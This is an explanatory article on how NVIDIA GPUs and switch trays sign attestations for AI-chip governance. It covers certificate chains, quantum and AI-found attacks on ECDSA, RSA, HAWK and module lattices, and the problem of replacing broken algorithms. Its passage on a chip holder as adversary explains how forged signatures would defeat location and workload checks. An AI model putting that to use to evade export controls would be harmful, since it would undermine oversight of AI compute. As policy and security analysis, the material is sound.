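# Replacing broken cryptography in AI chip attestation: algorithm change, post-quantum migration and downgrade attacks

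## What does an AI chip sign, and for how long must the signature be trusted?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large neural networks. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. Recent models contain a private cryptographic key and can use it to sign statements about their identity, the firmware they have loaded and how their owner has configured them. Such a signed statement is called an attestation, and the remote party that checks it and decides whether to accept it is called the verifier. Cloud customers use attestation to make sure that their data goes to a genuine GPU with genuine firmware. Proposals to govern AI computing power would use it for the harder task of providing evidence about where exported chips are and what they compute.

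Attestation evidence is only as trustworthy as the algorithm used to sign it, and algorithms become less secure over time. Computers get faster, cryptanalysts find shortcuts, and AI systems have begun to find attacks too. A large quantum computer would break most signature algorithms now in use. But part of a chip's cryptography is fixed in silicon at the factory and can't be changed. If an algorithm fails while the chip is still in use, someone has to replace it without leaving the old one available to anyone trying to cheat.

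### Hashes, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-384, the function NVIDIA uses, produces 384 bits. Nobody should be able to find two different files with the same hash (collision resistance) or construct a file that matches a given hash (pre-image resistance). A hash can therefore stand in for the file, and anyone who knows the hash of the genuine firmware can recognise that firmware by hashing it. Finding a collision in an ideal function with an n-bit output takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For SHA-384 that is 2^192 steps, or 192 bits of security. Real functions can be weaker than the ideal. SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit output, should have offered 80 bits of collision resistance, but in 2005 it turned out to offer fewer, according to *Considerations for Achieving Crypto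 Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the cryptographic standards for federal agencies.

A digital signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing takes the private key and a message and produces a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and checks whether the signature is valid. The scheme is secure if nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after collecting signatures on many messages they chose.

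The scheme that matters most here is ECDSA on an elliptic curve called P-384. The curve comes with a public starting point G and a rule for adding points, so that dG means G added to itself d times. The private key is a random number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. To sign a message, the signer:

1. hashes the message to a number z;
2. picks a fresh secret random number k and takes r to be the horizontal coordinate of the point kG;
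3. computes s = k⁻¹(z + rd), where all arithmetic is modulo n, the number of distinct multiples of G.

The signature is the pair (r, s), 96 bytes in all. The verifier computes the point s⁻¹zG + s⁻¹rQ and accepts if its horizontal coordinate equals r. This works because Q = dG, so the sum is s⁻¹(z + rd)G, which is kG again. Only someone who knows d can find a valid s, and the best known method for recovering d from Q on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^192 steps. RSA, an older scheme that NVIDIA uses for checking firmware, depends instead on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors.

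A signature ties a message to a public key but doesn't show who holds that key. A certificate identifies the holder. It is a short document, signed by an issuer, stating that a particular public key belongs to that holder. The issuer has a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up a certificate chain to a root, which is self-signed. Because there is no higher issuer to confirm the root, the verifier must already hold a copy of it. A trust anchor is a public key, or the hash of one, that a device or verifier accepts in this way without further proof. For an AI chip, the root normally belongs to the manufacturer, and an endorsement is the certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that a key belongs to a genuine chip.

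The chip also needs a fixed starting point. When it powers on, it runs a small program from memory that nobody can change. That program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and that piece does the same for the one after it. All the later checks depend on the first program, which is called the root of trust. Chips commonly keep the data for these checks (the hash of the manufacturer's key, a secret unique to the device, counters for firmware versions) in fuses, which are on-chip memory that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can erase.

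### One attestation from start to finish

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes much of the attestation process of NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU. NVIDIA publishes only an overview of the process, so the researchers intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software and extracted the reports and certificates.

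A remote attestation starts when the verifier picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip as a challenge. Without the nonce, the chip's holder could record a good attestation, load different firmware, and then replay the recording whenever anyone asked for an attestation.

In attestation, measuring a component means hashing its code or settings. An H100's report has room for 64 of these measurements, plus a block of data that identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions. The chip signs the nonce N and the measurements M together, so the verifier receives N, M and σ = Sign(attestation key, N ‖ M), where ‖ denotes concatenation. Changing either N or M invalidates σ.

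Two private keys stand behind σ on the H100. NVIDIA burns a device identity key into the fuses during manufacture, and it never changes. As the GPU boots, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its early firmware and derives from the mixture a second key, the attestation key, for which the identity key signs a certificate. Different early firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. (DICE, an industry standard for device identity, and Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, build on the same idea.)

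The verifier must then establish whose key this is. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates on the H100: attestation, device identity, provisioner, model and root. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver software supplies the rest. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a fake one. It also uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

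Finally, the verifier has to decide whether the measurements are acceptable, which requires reference hashes to compare them with. NVIDIA publishes these for each driver and firmware release in signed files that have their own certificate chain. The verifier downloads the files for the reported versions, checks their signatures, and compares each measurement with the allowed values. Any mismatch causes rejection. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the same process and calls the reference values "golden" measurements. Verifiers can also leave the checking to a service that NVIDIA runs. The result then includes an overall true or false and the nonce, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

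The verifier relies on the signatures on the report, the reference files, and the certificate chains behind both. It also depends on the firmware signatures that the chip checked while booting. A weakness in any of these signatures could mislead the verifier, though some failures would do far more damage than others.

### Which algorithms NVIDIA documents

For one product NVIDIA publishes a component-by-component list of its attestation algorithms. The product is the GB200 NVL switch system, which links the GPUs of a GB200 rack to one another. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers five signing components on a switch tray:

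| Component that signs | What it attests | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust of the management controller (BMC) | The controller's firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
| Root of trust of the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | The FPGA's configuration | SPDM 1.1 |
| Root of trust of the tray's own processor | The processor's boot firmware | SPDM 1.1 |
| Root of trust of the NVSwitch chip | The switch chip's firmware | SPDM 1.1 |
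| TPM attached to the tray's processor | Operating-system bootloaders and boot settings | TPM quote |

In every row the only hash function is SHA-384 and the only signature algorithm is ECDSA P-384.

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is an industry standard for communication between the components of a computer. A requester queries a responder, which returns certificates and signed measurements. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a separate security device with a set of registers that software cannot set to arbitrary values. When the boot software loads a component with hash h, the TPM replaces the register's value R with H(R ‖ h), where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they were loaded. A TPM quote is a signature over a chosen set of registers and the verifier's nonce.

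A verifier outside the tray never communicates directly with the four SPDM components. The management controller gathers their measurements and passes them on, so the evidence travels through equipment that the tray's operator runs, and the signature protects it on the way. One of NVIDIA's two interfaces makes the nonce optional, and the management controller generates one if the caller leaves it out. A remote verifier that accepted a reply with a nonce generated this way would have no assurance that the reply was fresh.

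NVIDIA's sample reply includes two text fields that name the hash and signature algorithms, so a different algorithm could appear there. But the list gives no alternative to ECDSA P-384, so all five components would lose their only documented way of signing if someone broke it.

The list covers the switches but not the GPUs they connect. Public material on the GPUs is mainly about how they boot. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* identifies the root of trust inside Hopper GPUs and the next generation, Blackwell, as a dedicated processor called the FSP, which starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the GPU has power. The driver sends the FSP the location of the next firmware stage, along with a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key of about 3,000 bits and an RSA signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that stage, which then checks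 and starts the GPU's main management firmware. Barker and colleagues estimate that RSA at this size gives roughly 128 bits of security against ordinary computers. An attack on RSA would therefore threaten the GPU's firmware checks, while an attack on ECDSA would threaten the signatures made by the neighbouring switches.

It is unclear which processor on the chip handles attestation. NVIDIA's engineers assigned it to the FSP in a talk, but in its patents the company assigns it to another processor, SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2 and think the difference matters little for security, because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. They also infer from NVIDIA's driver code that SEC2 can take part in starting Blackwell's firmware, whereas the Linux documentation describes a boot on Hopper and Blackwell without SEC2. Some boards also carry an external root of trust, a Microchip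 controller that checks the FSP's firmware alongside the FSP's own boot memory. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, seems to have no comparable public description yet, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its boot process still depends on RSA.

### What governments want to use it for

Current policy mostly concerns location. A verifier can work out how far away a chip could be by timing its answer to a challenge. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after t seconds is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. An answer after one millisecond puts it within 150 kilometres. The signature shows that the answer came from a particular chip. If someone could forge it, an ordinary computer in a permitted country could answer for a GPU that had left the country.

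NVIDIA already offers Fleet Intelligence, software that it says collects signed measurements from GPUs and sends them to the company's attestation service. The software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and its records feed audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best,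 according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to tell which country a GPU is in in most cases, but it is too imprecise to identify a building.

Researchers have proposed more ambitious uses. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, signed by a regulator or the manufacturer, for a limited amount of computation. The chip would verify the signature rather than produce it, and a holder who could forge the signature could make unlimited licences. Under workload verification, chips would sign hashes of a model's state at intervals during training, so that an inspector could later rerun parts of the declared training and check whether the results matched. A broader design, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would seal the AI chip together with a secure processor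 that enforced agreed rules on the chip's use. The parties could update those rules by signing new ones.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the US bill closest to making any of this compulsory. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures and includes periodic on-site audits as an option. Commerce would choose among these, so it could implement the Act without any cryptographic attestation, although the option of having chips answer location pings would presumably need it.

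Accounts conflict on whether that option is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives said privately that the company could do it, but did not put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both positions from MIT Technology Review.

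*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 supporters were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, a move that Beijing denounced. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so attaching measures to it is a dependable way to get them enacted. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. His was the last approval they needed before going into the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reported his endorsement. As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act is not law, and the final wording could still differ from the committee's version.

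### The holder as adversary

NVIDIA designed its GPU attestation for cloud customers who do not trust the cloud. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control the host machine and its operating system, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, load other firmware, or pull the GPU out of its slot. The model excludes attackers who open the chip's package to probe the silicon, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

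When attestation is used for governance, the attacker may be the chip's holder, such as a smuggler or a government training a kind of model it promised not to train. A government might own thousands of chips, could ruin some of them in a laboratory, and would have years to work, so physical attacks are harder to set aside. The holder also controls the chip's network connection, can refuse updates, and can wait for a weakness that seems likely to appear later.

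If the signature algorithm were broken, this attacker would not need a laboratory. The certificate chain contains the chip's public keys, and the chip's holder can read it. A holder who could compute the private key from the public one could sign any measurements and answer any nonce without using the chip, and the resulting attestation would pass the verifier's checks.

### Three lifetimes

How long the cryptography must last depends on what the attestation is for. In a live check, the verifier relies on a signature for only seconds, and the nonce has no further use once the verifier has accepted the answer. But the chip answers challenges for as long as it is in service, and its identity key and boot memory are fixed at manufacture, so the algorithms behind them must stay secure for that whole service life. Export controls may well lengthen it, since a buyer who cannot get new chips has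 good reason to keep old ones running.

A rule or agreement may last for a different length of time than the chips it covers. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two measures accompanying the Chip Security Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. An arms-control treaty can last for decades. A long-lived rule would cover several generations of chips. As long as it counted the oldest of them, its verifiers would have to keep accepting whatever algorithms those chips could sign with, so the rule would be only as secure as the oldest algorithm it accepted.

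Signatures on archived records may have to be trusted the longest. Suppose a state's chips sign a record of a training run in 2027, and inspectors need to rely on that signature in a dispute in 2040. If someone has broken the algorithm by then, a forger can produce a different record, date it 2027 and sign it with a key that was secure that year. The inspectors cannot tell from the signatures alone which record is real. Replacing the algorithm in newer chips does not protect records that already exist.

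Past replacements of cryptographic algorithms have been slow. Barker and colleagues count 23 years for the move from the Triple DES cipher to AES, from the publication of the AES standard in 2001 until NIST disallowed Triple DES in 2024. After problems with SHA-1 emerged in 2005, NIST urged federal agencies in 2006 to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, and it now recommends phasing out SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030. The minimum RSA key for federal signatures rose from 1,024 bits in 2000 to 2,048 in 2013. These transitions involved whole industries, with many vendors who had to stay compatible with one another. A single manufacturer with a handful of verifiers could probably act much faster. However, some owners of AI chips might resist the change on purpose, whereas the owners of old banking systems were only slow.

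The ability to make such a change is called cryptographic agility. Barker and colleagues define it as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in protocols, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure "while preserving security and ongoing operations". For a computing system, they say this means being able to adopt new algorithms and to stop using vulnerable ones, both without disrupting the running system. A manufacturer could provide the first ability with a firmware update, if the hardware allows it. The second is harder when the chip's holder is the adversary, because a holder who can forge the old signature wants verifiers to keep accepting it.

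Some devices lack both abilities. Barker and colleagues give the example of products with a fixed RSA key size, which their owners have to replace once that size becomes too small. They judge it generally cheaper to design for the change from the start. Besides the expense, replacing exported AI chips would mean asking a possibly hostile holder to give up working hardware.

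## How could the algorithms behind attestation break, and how soon?

An attestation key is useless once someone else can compute it from the public key or forge signatures without it. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large quantum computer could compute ECDSA and RSA private keys, but it is uncertain when anyone will build one. An ordinary computer could also compute them, given a good enough algorithm. In 2026 AI systems began to find better attacks, some of them on the post-quantum schemes meant to replace ECDSA and RSA.

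### Why Shor's algorithm recovers a private key

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. A set of qubits can hold a superposition, which is a weighted combination of many numbers, and the computer can apply a function to all of them at once. Measuring the result gives only one of the values, at random, so a quantum computer can't try every key and read off the right one. It is good at finding repeating patterns, however. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes most of the possible results cancel out and leaves those that reveal how the function repeats. The mathematician Peter Shor showed that finding such a pattern is enough to break RSA and to find discrete logarithms, the problem ECDSA relies on being hard.

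For RSA, the function is f(x) = aˣ mod N, where N is the public product of two secret primes and a is almost any smaller number. Its values repeat every r steps. With N = 15 and a = 7, they run 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4 and so on, so r = 4. Since aʳ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, N divides aʳ − 1, which equals (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1). Each of these two factors usually shares one prime with N. In the example, they are 48 and 50, which share 3 and 5 with 15. If r is odd or the factors don't split the primes this way, the attacker picks another a. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding r, including computing the private key from the two primes.

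For ECDSA the attacker knows G and Q = dG and wants d. The function takes two numbers, f(a, b) = aG + bQ, which equals (a + bd)G. Adding 1 to b and subtracting d from a leaves the value unchanged, so the repeating pattern contains the private key. The attack has four steps:

1. Prepare a superposition of all pairs (a, b) with both numbers between 0 and n − 1.
2. Compute f and measure its value. Only the pairs that give this value remain, and for all of them a + bd is the same modulo n.
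3. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to both numbers. Everything cancels except pairs (u, v) with v = ud mod n.
4. Measure one such pair and compute d = vu⁻¹ mod n.

Longer keys help very little against a quantum attack. The number of operations the attack needs grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so moving from a 256-bit curve to P-384 multiplies the work by about 3.4. The same move multiplies the work of the best published attack on an ordinary computer by 2^64.

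### How large the quantum computer would have to be

Physical qubits make errors too often to run a long computation, so engineers combine hundreds of them into one error-corrected "logical" qubit. Estimates of the resources an attack needs therefore give the numbers of both logical and physical qubits. They also give the number of Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time.

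The leading estimate of the quantum resources needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by Google's quantum computing group and its collaborators. They designed two circuits for attacking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations, either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take about 20 minutes. They compare this with a previous estimate of about 9 million physical qubits for a photonic machine.

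The researchers kept the circuits secret because they think the details of quantum attacks have become too dangerous to publish. They published a zero-knowledge proof instead, which lets anyone check a claim without learning the details. It shows that they have circuits of the stated sizes that correctly add curve points, the part of the attack that needs the most computation, on 9,000 random inputs. The estimates of physical qubits and running time depend on further assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at this scale.

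*Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (April 2026) notes that reducing the use of one resource often increases the use of another. An earlier design that Babbush and colleagues cite needs only 1,100 logical qubits for a 256-bit curve but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, which would make it extremely slow.

NVIDIA's documented attestation signatures use P-384, for which the paper gives no separate figures. The paper's circuits need about 4.5n logical qubits for an n-bit curve, or about 1,700 for P-384. If the gate count grows with the cube of n, the attack would take a little over an hour per key on the same kind of machine.

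Breaking RSA takes a larger quantum computation than breaking elliptic curves, because RSA keys are much longer at the same level of security. Babbush and colleagues mention a recent design called Pinnacle that would factor a 2,048-bit RSA number with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. But it would take nearly a month, and each qubit would have to connect to ten others in a layout that doesn't fit on a flat chip. For attacking curves, they consider half a million qubits in a simple flat grid better understood and probably more feasible to build. The RSA keys in NVIDIA's GPU boot process are about 3,000 bits long and would be harder to break than a 2,048-bit key. A quantum computer would probably break P-384 before it could break these RSA keys, even though P-384 is much stronger against ordinary computers.

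A quantum computer's speed matters less for attacks on chips than for attacks on Bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues distinguish "on-spend" attacks, which must find a key in the minutes before a payment becomes final, from "at-rest" attacks on public keys that have been exposed for a long time. An attack on a chip's identity key is at-rest, because the chip's certificate shows the public key for the chip's whole life. The attacker needs to compute the private key only once and can take a long time to do it. Quantum computers built from neutral atoms or trapped ions run 100 to 1,000 times slower than superconducting ones. At that speed, a P-384 key might take several days to two months to break, which is still short compared with a chip's service life.

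### When such a computer might exist

Forecasts are much vaguer than the resource estimates. Babbush and colleagues give no date. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that experts who commented on the lattice results in early December said quantum computers were still years away from use outside research laboratories. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2031 to replace the signatures on their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. These deadlines suggest that officials thought they had several years, though they are not forecasts.

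Babbush and colleagues complain that discussions of when quantum attacks will arrive often ignore the latest resource estimates. The complaint seems right, because a forecast depends on both how fast quantum hardware grows and how large it has to be. Their own estimate of the hardware needed to break a 256-bit curve is nearly 20 times lower than the earlier one, so a forecaster who tracked only hardware growth would have dated the attack too late. They also point out that researchers have studied quantum attacks on RSA more than attacks on elliptic curves, so the estimate for curves may fall further. Better error-correcting codes would also lower it, and researchers have started using AI to search for them.

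### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

An announcement on 2 December 2026 made it harder to treat quantum computers as the only serious threat to ECDSA and RSA. The NSA and two other US federal cyber offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but assessed that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics rather than in anyone's software, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

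Neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms. They also have not explained whether the attacks break anything outright or only weaken an assumption (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Several specialists have tried to identify the algorithms from guidance the NSA published at the same time. The key passage tells operators to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists, including "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" (quoted in Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might serve for a while.

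*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers, unlike most people, often call an algorithm "broken" if any attack on it takes less computation than advertised, even if the attack is still impractical. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the matter and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

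The NSA's wording is weak evidence by itself. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe the flagged algorithms as broken or weakened, and that the NSA currently approves none of them for national-security systems. Garrett explains that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean it is insecure. Schneier's source and Prince's briefing add some evidence, but neither is a published attack.

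If Valsorda is right, the algorithms that NVIDIA documents are among the safer ones for now. The switch components sign with P-384, and the GPUs check firmware with RSA at about 3,000 bits, close to the 3,072-bit RSA that the NSA guidance suggests as a stopgap. But P-384 is the same kind of curve as P-256, so a mathematical attack on P-256 could well work on P-384 too, though it would take more computation. As a hypothetical example, if a new attack reduced the work of breaking an n-bit curve from 2^(n/2) to 2^(n/3) operations, P-256 would drop from 128 bits of security to about 85, which a wealthy attacker might be able to break. P-384 would drop from 192 bits to 128 and remain out of reach until someone improved the attack. Valsorda regards P-384 only as a stopgap for much the same reason.

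### How an AI system weakened HAWK

If ECDSA and RSA are threatened, the obvious response is to move to post-quantum signatures, but most of these are newer and have had less scrutiny. HAWK, one of the schemes submitted after NIST asked for additional post-quantum signatures in 2022, survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours of work, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

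HAWK is a lattice scheme. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made of all the whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which the attacker sees two descriptions of the same lattice, one of them rotated, and must find the rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that attackers could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, called a nontrivial automorphism, if they could find it efficiently. Those researchers had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry, and Mythos later found one.

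The expected number of operations needed to recover the private key of HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published code that runs the attack. Larger versions remain impractical to break because the attack still takes exponential time, but the attack halves the effective key size. HAWK's designers could restore the original security by doubling the keys, but the scheme would lose the compactness that made it attractive. HAWK has since dropped out of the NIST competition.

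The attack doesn't apply to other lattice schemes, but it took little human expertise or money to find, which should worry anyone choosing an algorithm for a chip. The person supervising Mythos had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly helped with project management. The computing bill was about $100,000. Many governments and companies could afford to repeat this on any scheme they like, and they needn't publish what they find.

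HAWK was only a candidate, and NIST holds its competitions partly to expose flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. Other candidates have failed more completely, including SIKE, a post-quantum key-exchange scheme that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But if a scheme is broken after a manufacturer has put it in boot memory, every chip already sold will still contain it.

### What Anthropic found about module lattices

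On 30 November Anthropic published a more far-reaching result about the lattices behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, and ML-KEM, its standard for exchanging keys. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is the main public evaluation so far.

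Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. It starts with a public table of numbers A and a secret list s. Multiplying them and adding a list e of small random errors, modulo a number q, gives t = As + e mod q. The attacker knows A and t and has to find s. Without the errors, these would be ordinary simultaneous equations, which a computer can solve quickly, but the errors make every known method impractical once the lists are long enough.

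A large table of unrelated numbers is slow to handle, so the standards use a structured one. In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, A is a 4-by-4 grid of polynomials with 256 coefficients each. These 4,096 numbers replace a 1,024-by-1,024 table, which would hold more than a million. The number of coefficients in each polynomial is the degree n, and the number of polynomials in each row is the rank k. Lattices built this way are called module lattices. Cryptographers have long known that the extra regularity might help an attacker, but Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks treat structured lattices like any others.

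Anthropic's algorithm exploits the structure. It needs a quantum computer and runs in time n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this running time is "quasi-polynomial", which is slower than any polynomial in n but far faster than an exponential. For example, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) and the exponential 2^(n/4) both equal 2^64 at n = 256. At n = 512 the first is 2^81 and the second is 2^128, and the gap keeps widening as n grows. Raising n therefore adds much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers used to believe.

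All versions of ML-DSA keep n = 256 and get stronger by using more polynomials, up to an 8-by-7 grid in ML-DSA-87. A higher rank k makes the new attack slower, because k is in the exponent of its running time. At n = 256, the attack is hopeless in its current form. CIRG's members used AI models to optimise it and to estimate how much computation it would need, on assumptions that favoured the attacker. They concluded that breaking ML-DSA-44 this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation than that but are still far beyond practical reach.

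As a rough calculation, 256^(log₂ 256) is only 2^64, so most of the running time must come from the rank and from constants that the formula leaves out, which multiply the exponent. A multiplier of 16 gives 2^1024. To bring the running time down to 2^128, someone would have to reduce the multiplier to about 2. That would be an enormous speed-up, but cryptanalysts sometimes find savings in exponents, as the HAWK attack showed. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon and considers their effect on practical schemes the key open question.

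FN-DSA, another NIST lattice signature, uses the same general kind of lattice, with a degree of 512 or 1,024. Its stronger version gets its extra security from a higher degree, so the new scaling law seems to apply more directly to FN-DSA than to ML-DSA. But Ryan says the result does not break FN-DSA.

### How far confidence has shifted

Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as writing that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Confidence in unstructured lattices rose, because Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on them and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that mainstream schemes built on unstructured lattices are secure. Part of that evidence is a failure to find attacks, so its strength depends on how thoroughly Anthropic's models searched. CIRG asks AI companies to report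 in future which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each one.

Official advice on the standards has not changed. On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also urged organisations to move to those standards faster and, according to Soghoian, promised an earlier schedule for retiring the algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Soghoian points out that NIST's confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, not the undisclosed discoveries. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI does cover those discoveries, but readers have only the companies' word for it. Ryan advises people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

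There are also new classical attacks, which would run on ordinary computers. In a footnote, CIRG mentions recent, slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held that certain basic logic puzzles take exponential time in the worst case, and many results in computer science assumed it. "Slightly subexponential" means that the exponent in the running time grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem, as in 2^(n/log n). This may make no difference at the sizes used in real schemes, and CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation an attack on ML-DSA would take. But these attacks wouldn't need a quantum computer, so progress on them could matter sooner.

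### A false alarm in August

A more dramatic claim against lattices had already failed in the summer. In *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, a draft dated 31 July, Simon (2026) announced a fast quantum algorithm that would have solved learning with errors itself. A correct result of that kind would threaten both unstructured and structured lattices. According to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026), Daniel Simon works at Amazon Web Services, and the draft appeared on a public archive on 6 August without peer review.

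In the dihedral coset problem, the solver must find a hidden number s from many quantum states. Each state is an equal superposition of (0, x) and (1, x + s), with a new random x. Measuring a state directly yields one half of the pair and destroys the other, so the solver has to combine many states to find s. Oded Regev had shown years earlier that a fast solution would also solve important lattice problems.

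By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had refuted the claim. They proved that Simon's algorithm cannot work, so a better analysis could not rescue it, as one might have if they had only found a gap in his proof. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) traces the failure to information that the algorithm discards. Measurements in its early steps produce numerical labels, but after the third step it has used only a few leading bits computed from them. A version of the refutation for the proof checker Lean is also public.

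The refutation leaves open whether some other algorithm could solve the problem. The episode does give an idea of how quickly a manufacturer would have to judge such news. For about nine days, anyone responsible for chips with lattice signatures faced an unrefuted public claim, from an author at a serious company, that the mathematics behind those signatures had failed. A manufacturer that burned a switch to another algorithm into its chips' fuses during those days could not have reversed it.

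### Hash functions

Attestation also depends on hash functions, and some post-quantum signatures depend only on them. Attacks in 2026 weakened hash functions only slightly. Anthropic's July announcement included improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a specialised hash function. A tenfold improvement removes just over three bits of security. NVIDIA's attestation uses neither function.

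Quantum computers help much less against hash functions than against ECDSA, because a good hash function has no repeating pattern for Shor's method to find. The best general quantum attack, Grover's search algorithm, needs about 2^(n/2) steps to find an input matching a given n-bit hash, compared with about 2^n on an ordinary computer. For SHA-384, that is still about 2^192 steps. Babbush and colleagues consider Grover's algorithm no danger to Bitcoin mining, which is essentially a race to find inputs with suitable hashes.

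### A replacement may need replacing

Moving a chip from ECDSA to ML-DSA replaces an algorithm that has a known quantum attack with one that has no known practical attack of any kind. CIRG recommends the move because breaking today's algorithms would take far fewer quantum resources than a new attack on lattices. But ML-DSA may also need to be replaced. NIST published it in August 2024, and within 28 months Anthropic had found the new attack, which targets ML-DSA's family of lattices and scales far better than experts had believed possible. A chip made in 2027 could easily still be in use after several more such discoveries.

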